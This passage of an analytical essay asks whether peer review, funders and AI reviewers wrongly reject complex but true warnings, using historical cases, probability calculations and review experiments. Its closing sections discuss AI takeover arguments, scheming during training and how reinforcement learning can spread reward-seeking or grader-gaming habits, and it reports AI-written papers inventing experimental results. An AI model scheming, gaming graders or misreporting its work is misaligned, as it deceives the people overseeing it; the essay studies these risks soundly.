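The airborne claim was complex mainly because it added another route of infection and relied on the physics of small particles, but its basic idea, that people breathe in the virus, is easy to understand. Jimenez and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the delay, including the cost of better masks and ventilation, shortages of equipment and officials' defensiveness towards outsiders. Several of the paper's contributors had argued publicly for airborne spread, so they were also explaining why others had been slow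 to agree with them. Their history makes a strong case that the droplet rule was too entrenched, but it doesn't separate the effects of complexity, cost and defensiveness.

### Cases that count against the pattern

Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, rejects the common account that scientists dismissed a true theory because nobody could explain how continents move. When geologists debated the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener's theory in the 1920s, they discussed several possible mechanisms. Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in the mantle carry the continents along, which is close to the modern explanation, and many geologists read and cited his work.

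Oreskes gives three other reasons why American geologists were so hostile to drift. They believed good scientists weigh several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have settled on one and then looked for support. Drift also conflicted with the model they used successfully to explain how mountains float on denser rock. And it implied that present conditions might be a poor guide to the past, which threatened the way they did geology.

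The traditional explanation for the rejection of continental drift still has defenders. Pellegrini (2019) quotes a 2004 account that blames both the lack of a convincing mechanism and the difficulty of testing the theory. This is partly compatible with the view that a mechanism had been published, because a published mechanism needn't convince people. But *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that, contrary to what many historians had thought, the papers at a 1926 symposium weren't strong enough to justify rejecting every form of continental movement. In the 1960s, researchers found magnetic stripes in the sea floor that matched its gradual spreading, and most of the remaining resistance collapsed.

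Continental drift doesn't fit the idea that filters favour simple theories. It explained matching fossils, rocks and ancient climates with one process, and American geologists disliked it partly because it was ambitious and unifying. Many preferred to believe that narrow strips of land had once joined the continents and then sunk, though the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain. Yet *Historic Dispute*, an encyclopedia article, lists geologists' commitment to simplicity among the reasons drift seemed unacceptable. Both accounts can be right, because drift needed fewer separate explanations but geologists had to accept a process they had never observed.

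The cause of stomach ulcers is a clearer example of a simple truth that met resistance. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall argued that a bacterium, now named *Helicobacter pylori*, causes many ulcers. Most doctors blamed stress and excess acid, and many doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed inflammation, though not an ulcer. Trials then showed that ulcers returned much less often after antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers. Warren and Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

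Their claim involved one main cause and a cheap treatment, so complexity can't explain the resistance. Some of the ten-year delay was reasonable, since doctors needed the trials. The slogan "bacteria cause ulcers" is also too simple. Most infected people never get an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that bacteria don't.

*The Population Bomb*, a 1968 bestseller by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, contained a simple warning that many people believed but that turned out to be wrong. Ehrlich argued that population was outgrowing the food supply and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did occur, but they killed a few million people at most. Farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice, used more fertilizer and irrigated more land. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

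Ehrlich's failed warning is hard to defend on the grounds that it prompted people to prevent the disaster, because he had written that the deaths would happen whatever emergency programmes people began. His argument was short because it left out how farmers, governments and families would respond. Including them would have made it more complicated, but also less alarming and more accurate.

Doctors have also been right to reject elaborate theories. In the nineteenth century, some people thought cholera spread from person to person, while others thought it came from bad air. Neither side could explain every outbreak. Under a compromise known as *contingent contagionism*, a disease could be contagious in impure air but not in healthy air. Its supporters could therefore use the state of the air to explain whether or not a patient's neighbours fell ill. During the London epidemic of 1854, the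 doctor John Snow noticed that cases clustered around a water pump in Broad Street and persuaded the local council to remove its handle. Researchers eventually established that cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water.

Chapin and his successors were right to reject the elaborate miasma theory as an explanation of cholera, because it could fit almost any result and the evidence supported another explanation. The theory still contained some truth about other diseases, since airborne infections do spread more easily in badly ventilated rooms. Chapin and his successors went too far when they dismissed airborne spread in general.

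### The cases side by side

For each case, the table classifies the claim that later evidence tested. Another historian might reasonably change some entries, especially those on complexity.

| Claim | Sense in which it was complex | First response | Was complexity the reason? | Outcome and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry: heat moves more easily deep in the Earth | One extra part in the model | Kelvin rejected it; most others ignored it | Partly, along with deference to Kelvin | Right: later calculations of flow in the mantle |
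| Cloud reactions destroy Antarctic ozone | Many interacting causes | Forecasters left them out | No clear sign of it | Right: chlorine measurements in 1987 |
| Cold O-rings make the launch unsafe | Several steps | Managers overruled the engineers | No, they demanded proof | Right: the accident and its investigation |
| COVID-19 spreads through the air | An extra route, unfamiliar physics | WHO and CDC resisted it | Possibly, along with cost and habit | Right: studies of transmission |
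| Continents move | One process, but a new one | Most American geologists rejected it | Mostly no | Right: magnetism of rocks and the sea floor |
| Bacteria cause many ulcers | Hardly complex | Many doctors doubted it | No | Right: antibiotic trials |
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Few causes and steps | Many readers accepted it | Does not apply | Wrong: famine deaths and harvests |
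| Cholera is contagious only in impure air | An extra condition for awkward cases | Doctors took it seriously, then dropped it | No, the evidence went against it | Wrong: spread through water |

Of the four cases that people might cite as evidence of a bias against complex truths, complexity plausibly contributed to the rejection in only two, Perry's and airborne transmission, and other factors contributed in both. More often, the people in charge had stopped examining an assumption. Kelvin assumed that the Earth was rigid, ozone forecasters concentrated on gases, and health officials trusted the droplet rule. A reviewer looking for this problem would list the assumptions behind the accepted view and ask when anyone last tested them, instead of counting the steps in the challenger's argument.

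A preference for undramatic conclusions could also look like a bias against complexity. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists have tended to be conservative when projecting the effects of warming, despite accusations that they are alarmist. If reviewers in some field avoid dramatic conclusions, they will reject alarming claims whether the arguments are simple or complex. Many complex risks are alarming, so a historian who records only the complexity of the arguments could easily mistake it for the reason they were rejected.

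### Why vindicated ideas can't give a rate

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident printed two plots of O-ring damage against temperature, the first covering only the flights with damage and the second covering every flight. The first plot can't show how much more often damage occurs in the cold, because it leaves out the flights without damage. A list of complex ideas that turned out to be true has the same defect, because it omits the true ideas that people accepted and the false ones they rejected.

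Suppose a historian finds ten complex warnings that a filter rejected and that later proved true. If there were 50 true complex warnings in all, the filter rejected 20% of them. If there were only 12, it rejected 83%. The list of ten is the same in either case, so it can't establish the rejection rate. To show a bias against complexity, the historian would also have to count the simple true warnings and find that the filter rejected a smaller share of them.

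People also forget most of the ideas that deserved rejection. Say the filter turned away 10 true complex warnings and 900 false ones, and that writers remember half of the true ones but only 1% of the false ones. They will remember 5 true warnings and 9 false ones:

among remembered rejections: 5/14 ≈ 36% true

among all rejections: 10/910 ≈ 1% true

With these invented figures, someone relying on memory would think a rejected complex warning had better than a one-in-three chance of being right, when the real chance was about one in ninety. This kind of forgetting is common. In the 1980s, the ozone hole had at least three serious explanations, each with several steps. One was that the spring Sun warmed the polar air, which rose and drew up air containing little ozone. Measurements of other gases showed that the air was sinking. Another was that high solar activity had created extra nitrogen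 oxides that destroyed the ozone, but researchers found unusually low levels of nitrogen oxides. Specialists such as Solomon record these rejected theories, while popular accounts mostly describe the chlorine explanation.

Hindsight also distorts the record by making the truth look simpler than it did at the time. Amy Shira Teitel recounts that after the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman twisted a small O-ring in a vise, dipped it in ice water and showed that it no longer sprang back. The demonstration made the danger obvious to anyone watching. But on the night before the launch, engineers had been arguing about a leak on a warm day, the timing of two seals and a temperature at which no shuttle had flown.

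Sometimes the simpler version is also wrong. England and his co-authors show in American Scientist that adding heat from radioactivity inside the Earth to Kelvin's calculation would hardly have changed his answer, although many people believe he failed because he didn't know about it. In his model, only heat from roughly the outer 100 kilometres could reach the surface in 100 million years, and that layer makes up about 5% of the mantle's volume. They suspect the myth lasted partly because the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a good story about announcing the discovery in front of Kelvin. The standard account of why NASA didn't report the ozone hole first may be wrong too, according to a 2017 post on the climate science blog RealClimate.

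These distortions bias the count in opposite directions. Forgetting false ideas makes rejected complex claims look more reliable than they were. Simplifying true ones can lead a historian to classify a complex truth as simple, which removes it from the list of complex ideas that people wrongly rejected. There is no reason to expect the two errors to be the same size, so we can't assume they cancel out.

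### A sample that would give a rate

A useful sample would consist of claims made before anyone knew which were true. Researchers could collect every warning that reached one organization in a fixed period, including those it accepted. The shuttle programme's reviews are a possible source, since engineers and contractors had to certify each part before a flight. But the Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in any of Challenger's readiness reviews, so researchers would also need letters, test reports and notes of calls to find warnings that nobody put on an official form.

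People who don't know the outcomes should then rate each warning's complexity from its original wording, with separate scores for assumptions, steps, causes and ease of reading. They should also record how alarming each warning was, how much the precaution would have cost and how senior the warning's author was, because any of these could explain a rejection. A different group should decide which warnings were true, using rules they set in advance. The researchers could then compare how often the organization rejected true complex warnings with how often it rejected true simple ones.

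The sample would have to be large. If it contained only 10 true complex warnings and the organization had rejected 6, the estimated rejection rate would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 31% to 83%. With 60 rejections out of 100, the interval would narrow to between 50% and 69%. If only 2% of complex warnings are true, finding 100 true ones would mean tracking about 5,000 warnings.

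Many rejected warnings would also remain untested, because often nobody funds a test once a warning is rejected. Suppose researchers confirm that 20 complex warnings were true and find that the organization rejected 8 of them, or 40%. If 20 other rejected warnings remain unresolved, the actual rejection rate for true warnings could be anywhere from 40%, if all 20 were false, to 70% (28 of 40), if all were true. Funding proper investigations of a random sample of rejected warnings would narrow this range.

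Even a good sample would apply mainly to the kind of filter it came from. NASA managers who approved a shuttle launch could learn within days whether it had flown safely, whereas a funder may wait decades to learn whether a warning about society was right. No sample can include a confirmed warning of extinction. Journals and funders are easier to study because they often keep the submissions they reject, and researchers have already measured some of their errors.

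## Estimating how many true warnings a filter rejects

A *false rejection* happens when a research filter rejects a true claim. How often a filter does this determines how much its rejections should change anyone's mind. The example below, which uses invented figures, shows why.

### A filter with invented numbers

Suppose a filter receives 100 simple claims, 30 of them true, and 100 complex claims, 10 of them true. It accepts 80% of the true simple claims and 20% of the false ones. It is stricter with complex claims, accepting 30% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, this is the result:

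| Claims | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 true simple | 24 | 6 |
| 70 false simple | 14 | 56 |
| 10 true complex | 3 | 7 |
| 90 false complex | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| All 200 | 45.5 | 154.5 |

The filter accepts 45.5 claims, and 27 of them (59%) are true, compared with 20% of the claims it receives. Anyone who sees only the accepted claims will think it works fairly well. But it also rejects 13 true claims, of which 6 are simple (20% of the true simple claims) and 7 are complex (70% of the true complex ones).

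Someone who hears that the filter rejected a claim wants to know how likely the claim still is:

simple: 6/62 ≈ 10%, down from 30%

complex: 7/92.5 ≈ 8%, down from 10%

The likelihood ratio explains the difference. The filter rejects 20% of true simple claims and 80% of false ones, a ratio of 0.25, so a rejection divides the odds that a simple claim is true by four. It rejects 70% of true complex claims and 95% of false ones, a ratio of 0.74. Because the filter rejects most complex claims whether they are true or not, a rejection is only weak evidence against them.

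A rejected complex claim is still probably false, because it was unlikely to begin with and rejection changes its probability only slightly. Acceptance is much more informative. The filter accepts 30% of true complex claims and 5% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 6, so acceptance raises the probability that a complex claim is true from 10% to 40%.

### When a rejection is strong evidence

The result depends mainly on how many true complex claims the filter accepts. The table varies that figure and leaves everything else the same.

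| True complex claims accepted | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | Probability after a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10% |
| 30% | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 5.5% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

If the filter accepted 80% of true complex claims, a rejection would be strong evidence that a complex claim is false. The share of false complex claims it accepts matters much less. Even if it accepted none of them, a rejection would only lower the probability that a claim is true from 10% to 7.2%, because the filter would still reject 70% of the true ones.

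The probability that a rejected complex claim is true also depends on the prior, which is the share of all complex claims that are true. A rejection lowers the probability from 1% to 0.7% if the prior is 1%, and from 50% to 42% if the prior is 50%.

Rejection by five independent filters like this one would reduce the probability from 10% to 2.4%. But if all five reject long arguments for the same reason, the last four rejections reduce it very little.

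Simple claims can have the same problem. If a journal has room for only a tenth of the true claims it receives, its rejections have a likelihood ratio of at least 0.9, however short the arguments are. Authors it rejects learn almost nothing about whether their papers are right.

This doesn't show that the filter should relax its standard. If it treated complex claims as it treats simple ones, it would accept 5 more true complex claims (8 instead of 3) but also 13.5 more false ones (18 instead of 4.5).

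### Two committees for the same papers

Researchers studying real filters rarely know which claims are true, but they can run a filter twice on the same claims and compare the results. NeurIPS has tested its peer review this way twice. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as program chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Two independent committees each reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

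The second experiment, in 2021, was larger. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, and when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9% of the time.

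The committees agreed even less about which papers deserved special attention. One chose 29 papers for talks or other highlights and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with only 3 in common. A flag is a kind of warning, and whether a paper's possible harms got a closer look depended heavily on who reviewed it.

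Not every disagreement was a mistake. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about them, and 48% of the responses were that the paper was borderline, 45% that the reviewer's own committee was right, and 7% that the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Some authors also put more effort into answering whichever set of reviews was more favourable, which may have increased the disagreement.

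It is tempting to read the 50.6% as the share of good papers that NeurIPS misses, but the experiment can't establish that. Suppose that each paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, and that the committees make their mistakes independently. All three rows below then fit the 2021 results:

| Papers that deserve acceptance | Chance of acceptance if deserving | Chance if not deserving | Rejected papers that deserved acceptance |
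|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 15% | 0.4% |
| 23% | 68% | 9% | 10% |
| 46% | 49% | 0% | 30% |

In the first row, the committees reject almost no good papers and disagree because each accepts different weak ones. In the last row, they accept no weak papers but reject half of the good ones. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how many papers deserved acceptance.

The experiment also can't detect mistakes that both committees make. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having many references would make consistent decisions, but not correct ones. Similarly, if all reviewers distrusted long arguments, both committees would reject the same papers, and this would count as agreement.

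As a rough check on correctness, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but positive (0.22). They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Among accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, which Cortes and Lawrence suspect reflects how clearly the paper was written.

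### What happened to rejected work

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals rejected 946 of them, and other journals later published 757 of those, according to Phys.org's *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014). The three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. Editors had rejected 12 of these without sending them to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection.

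If each of the 14 manuscripts had had an even chance of acceptance, the journals would have rejected them all only about once in 16,000 times, so the result shows that the journals weren't good at finding outstanding work. It doesn't show that they were biased against it, because they rejected about 92% of all the manuscripts that were eventually published. Editors rejecting at random at that rate would have missed all 14 about a third of the time (0.92¹⁴ ≈ 0.31).

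In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014) responded as executive editor of The BMJ, one of the three journals. Its editors look for papers that might affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, not ones that will attract citations. Bloom also noted that specialists judge whether a study is sound, while editors judge whether it suits the journal. A rejection for poor fit is therefore not evidence that the paper is wrong.

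On average, the journals' judgments were informative. Rejected manuscripts received fewer citations than accepted ones, and desk-rejected manuscripts received fewer than those that reviewers had read. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* also found elsewhere that manuscripts one journal had rejected received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them.

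Funders usually can't compare accepted and rejected proposals in this way, because the research they reject often never happens. In 2009, however, a US economic stimulus law paid for medical research proposals that the National Institutes of Health would normally have turned down. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* reviews a study by Park, Lee and Kim that compared these proposals with normally funded ones. Normally funded proposals had a 7% chance of producing one of the most cited 5% of papers, compared with 4% for stimulus-funded proposals. The reviewers' lower scores did indicate weaker prospects, but a funder would have been wrong to treat those proposals as worthless. The gap might have been wider if the stimulus had also paid for the worst proposals.

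Desk rejections are the hardest decisions to check. Editors reject about 80% of submissions to *Science* before peer review, according to the University of Vermont. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* explains that a single editor often decides quickly after reading the title and abstract and glancing at the rest. When several editors of one journal screened the same submissions independently, they agreed only modestly, mostly because they judged novelty and likely interest differently. Although nobody seems to have tested it, this kind of screening probably puts arguments with many steps at a disadvantage, because an abstract has room for the conclusion but not for the reasons to believe each step.

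### How reviewers treat novel work

People usually cite research on novelty as evidence that filters treat some kinds of good work unfairly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a competition for research ideas at a US medical school, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and its novelty was the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

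Overall, more novel proposals received lower scores. A straight line fitted to the data put the most novel proposal 2.67 points below the least novel one on a ten-point scale. The most novel fifth of the proposals accounted for most of this gap. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty went with higher scores.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel each proposal was. They controlled for topic, length and the author's publication record in the 689 scores for which they had this information, but this didn't rule out the possibility that very novel proposals really are worse on average. Reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, so a funder who asked more reviewers would probably have got the same low average.

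The random assignment produced firmer evidence on expertise. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. A warning that spans economics, politics and machine learning might therefore get its harshest scores from the people who know each part best, and some of the faults they find will be real.

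Novel work can take years to attract attention even after it is published. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) studied 1,056,936 papers from 2001 and called a paper novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Only 11% did. The most novel 1% in each field had 40% higher odds of becoming one of the field's most cited 1%. If the usual chance is 1%, theirs was about 1.4%, so even these papers rarely became top-cited.

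In their first three years, however, these highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to reach that point. Novel papers were also more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. A funder who judges a research area by its citations after two or three years, or who asks only specialists in that area, could easily undervalue novel papers.

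Wang and colleagues also found that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor (roughly, the average number of citations per recent article) was 18% lower than that of journals publishing comparable papers. Leading journals may have rejected the novel papers, but the data include only published papers. Researchers with unusual work may instead have chosen more specialised journals.

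*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined peer review of submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, measuring novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. More novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted, the opposite of what a bias against novelty would predict. This held even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic about the manuscripts.

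The two studies may conflict because journals judge finished research, while the medical school's reviewers judged ideas. Reviewers have to judge a surprising plan without the data that would accompany a surprising result. If so, the medical school study is the better guide to grant applications for AI safety research, and the journal study is the better guide to completed experiments. This is only a guess, because the studies also measured novelty differently and covered different fields.

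### Language models as reviewers

Conferences now also have to consider how language models rate papers. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, rose from 7,404 in 2024 to 19,814 in 2026. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote almost all of the text in 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews, although the conference forbade this. AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, slightly higher than the 4.13 that human reviews gave.

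*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers respond to style. A language model rewrote each of 504 papers from ICLR 2026 in a confident and a cautious version with the same scientific content. The cautious versions contained about 14 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones fewer than one. Six AI models then reviewed the rewritten papers.

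All six models gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, between 1.3 and 7 times as often depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%. All six models also scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, so the effect was mostly a penalty for hedging. Rewriting the papers to imitate native and non-native English made little difference.

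This could matter a great deal for complex warnings. An honest author whose argument has six uncertain steps needs to hedge six times, and an AI reviewer may mark the paper down each time. The author could get a better score by sounding more certain than the evidence justifies. However, the experiment didn't test the rewritten papers on human reviewers, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers penalize hedging more than humans do. The models tested were also older than today's best.

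The evidence closest to AI safety comes from *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a conference with AI reviewers. It compared papers about the limitations and risks of AI models, such as studies of bias and of attacks that bypass safeguards, with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three AI models tested scored the papers on limitations and risks 0.3 to 0.5 points lower on a ten-point scale. Revising the papers didn't reliably help. Some papers on limitations or risks kept failing, and after five rounds of revision their average score from GPT-5.5 had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75. Li and colleagues suspect that training makes the models favour positive messages, but they didn't test this.

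Polishing had the opposite effect, raising the average score of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94 when an AI model polished 40% of the text. The simulation's acceptance threshold was 6. Papers written entirely by AI also scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics, even though the AI had predicted its experimental results without running the experiments. When people compared the 15 pairs in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI-written paper, they preferred the human one in 57% of judgments and the AI one in 33%.

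Other results are less worrying. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a publishing platform where AI reviewers scored AI-generated submissions lower than human-written ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the original papers agreed with human scores slightly more than human reviewers' scores agreed with one another. A model can therefore score ordinary papers reasonably and still score cautious ones unfairly.

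Researchers also dispute how well AI reviews separate good papers from bad ones. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, average human scores would rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, and AI scores about 71%. This comparison favours the human scores because people made the final decisions. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, in which reviews written entirely by AI gave ratings too similar to distinguish good papers from bad. A rejection by such a reviewer has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

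AI reviews also resemble one another more than human reviews do, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, so an editor shouldn't count three AI reviews as three independent opinions.

### What nobody has measured

None of these studies measured the complexity of an argument. The claim that bacteria cause ulcers was new but simple, and familiar claims can be complex, so novelty is a poor proxy for complexity. Citations are a poor proxy for truth, since researchers also cite influential papers that turn out to be wrong. Disagreement between committees doesn't show which of them was right.

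None of the studies covers alignment research specifically either. NeurIPS and ICLR both receive alignment papers, but the experiments there didn't report separate results for them. Separate results could be important, because *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a finding that papers with the same score have very different chances of acceptance depending on their topic. The studies of grants and journals mostly concern medicine and other natural sciences, where researchers can eventually test most claims. Nobody has published comparable error rates for AI safety funders, discussion forums or companies' release decisions.

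The acceptance rates of 30% and 5% for complex claims are therefore still guesses, and anyone using the calculation should try more than one value. Suppose a reader gives a complex warning a 10% chance of being true, and a funder then rejects it. If the funder accepts 5% of false complex warnings and rejects 70% of true ones, the chance falls to 7.6%. If it rejects only 30% of true ones, the chance falls to 3.4%. The reader can narrow this range by asking the funder why it rejected the warning. A lack of money is no evidence against the warning, but data showing that its second step is wrong may be enough to settle the matter.

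## Applying the checks to two warnings about AI

Without error rates for AI safety's own filters, readers have to judge a particular warning by examining its argument. The short case for takeover by misaligned AI and the longer case for gradual disempowerment both end with humanity permanently losing control of its future. Any difference in how people receive them therefore probably comes more from the arguments than from the stakes.

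### Takeover in four steps

Linch, who had complained that introductions to AI risk were needlessly complicated, published a four-step version in 2026. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The largest technology companies are building AI systems that will outperform people at almost every task of economic or military importance.
2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the real world.
3. Developers can't specify what the systems will pursue or verify what they will do. They can only shape them through training and hope that the result lasts.
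4. This could end very badly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from similar premises in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) but reach a much stronger conclusion. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so the systems end up with strange goals that nobody chose. In their view, a superintelligent system would pursue those goals at our expense and be able to defeat us, and we would not get a second attempt. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die.

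Linch's conclusion is easier to defend because it is weaker. "This could end very badly" is true even if the chance of disaster is 1%, whereas the book's title is true only if the chance is close to 100%. Showing that training usually gives AI systems acceptable goals would refute the title but barely weaken the four steps. A funder choosing between projects needs to know where the risk lies between those two figures, which neither version establishes.

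The four steps also leave some assumptions unstated. Someone who accepts the first three still has to decide whether the systems' goals will conflict with people's interests, whether gaining power would serve those goals, whether the systems could get that power, and whether people would fail to stop them in time. If each of these has an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of catastrophe is 41% (0.8⁴). At 95% each, it is 81%. Carlsmith's argument, which put the chance at about 5%, looks longer because he wrote out most of these steps, but it doesn't require more assumptions.

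Leaving out routes has the opposite effect, understating the risk. Suppose that companies deploy 50 very capable systems and that each has a 2% chance of seizing control. If the systems are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). But a few companies using similar training methods would probably produce systems with similar faults, so the combined chance could be much lower. The book's title implies that the first superintelligent system would be fatal, so its argument doesn't depend on these extra routes, but a more moderate version might.

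### Counting possible goals

Both versions depend on how training shapes a system's goals, but neither explains it. People often fill this gap with a *counting argument*: few goals are good for people and a vast number are bad, so a system whose goal nobody chose will probably have a bad one.

In a 2023 report, Carlsmith set out a more careful version about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training to gain power later. A system that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to do well in training and avoid being changed. Many more possible goals therefore lead to scheming, which might make training more likely to produce a schemer.

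Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a neural network learns from ten yes-or-no examples and then faces ten new ones. There are 1,024 ways (2¹⁰) to answer the new ones, all compatible with a perfect score on the old ones, and only one is completely right. If every way were equally likely, networks would almost never generalise. They often do, because training is more likely to produce some solutions than others. Counting the possibilities therefore doesn't help predict what training will produce unless someone shows that they are equally likely.

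Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He would count the programs a network could implement, giving more weight to those that are simple for it to learn. By that count, networks should generalise, since a program that captures the real pattern is usually simpler than one that memorises examples. The count might still favour schemers if scheming turned out to be simple to learn. Carlsmith relied mostly on the looser claim that there are enough ways to be a schemer for the possibility to deserve serious attention.

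The objection defeats an argument that only counts possible goals. Someone who argues only that "most possible goals are bad" has assigned equal priors to all goals without giving a reason, and Wrinch and Jeffreys's problem of dividing probability among infinitely many laws applies to goals too. But Belrose and Pope's example doesn't establish that training produces good goals. Both sides still need evidence about what training favours, and people can gather it.

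### What training favours

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more common. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model works out what the grader checks for. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, and the rest earn 0.4. If training simply reweighted attempts by their reward, the odds of this habit would grow by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4) in each round:

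- At the start: 1 to 4, or 20%
- After one round: 1.5 to 4, or 27%
- After ten rounds: about 14 to 1, or 94%

A habit that appeared in only one attempt in 1,000 would reach about 5% of attempts after ten rounds and 77% after twenty. Counting possible goals could at best estimate how common each one is at the start, and enough training can greatly change those frequencies.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a model of this kind using the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe evolution. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and reward, divided by the average reward. In the example above, that is 0.032/0.44, or the rise of about 7 points in the first round. In one of the paper's simulations, reward depended only on the quality of an action, but training still made a trait more common when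 it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. A harmful habit could therefore spread without earning any reward itself.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of a language model. The behaviours present before reinforcement learning were a useful guide to those present afterwards, but their frequency could change dramatically. The developers predicted the changes better when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage in reward. In their equation, the effect of each training batch on a behaviour is proportional to how often the behaviour occurs, so very rare behaviours would spread more slowly than in the simple model above.

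Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, provides a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. In an invented example, a trick works in only one kind of task and multiplies its odds by 1.5 in each round of that task, while the habit of asking what the grader wants works in every kind of task but multiplies its odds by only 1.1 per round. Over 100 rounds on the trick's one kind of task, the trick easily wins. If the rounds are spread evenly over 20 kinds of task, the trick gains in only five rounds, for a total factor of about 8 (1.5⁵), while the habit gains a factor of nearly 14,000 (1.1¹⁰⁰). *Physics of RL* reaches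 a similar result with its own toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win however unlikely it was at the start.

But a tendency to do what developers intend also works across many tasks. Training on varied tasks favours reward-seeking over that tendency only when graders reward something the developers didn't want, as when a program passes its tests by cheating. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training may favour a family of motivations that includes reward-seeking. But it says it is "far from certain" that any of them will arise, partly because developers have techniques that could make good motivations score almost as well.

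### Whether models side with their graders

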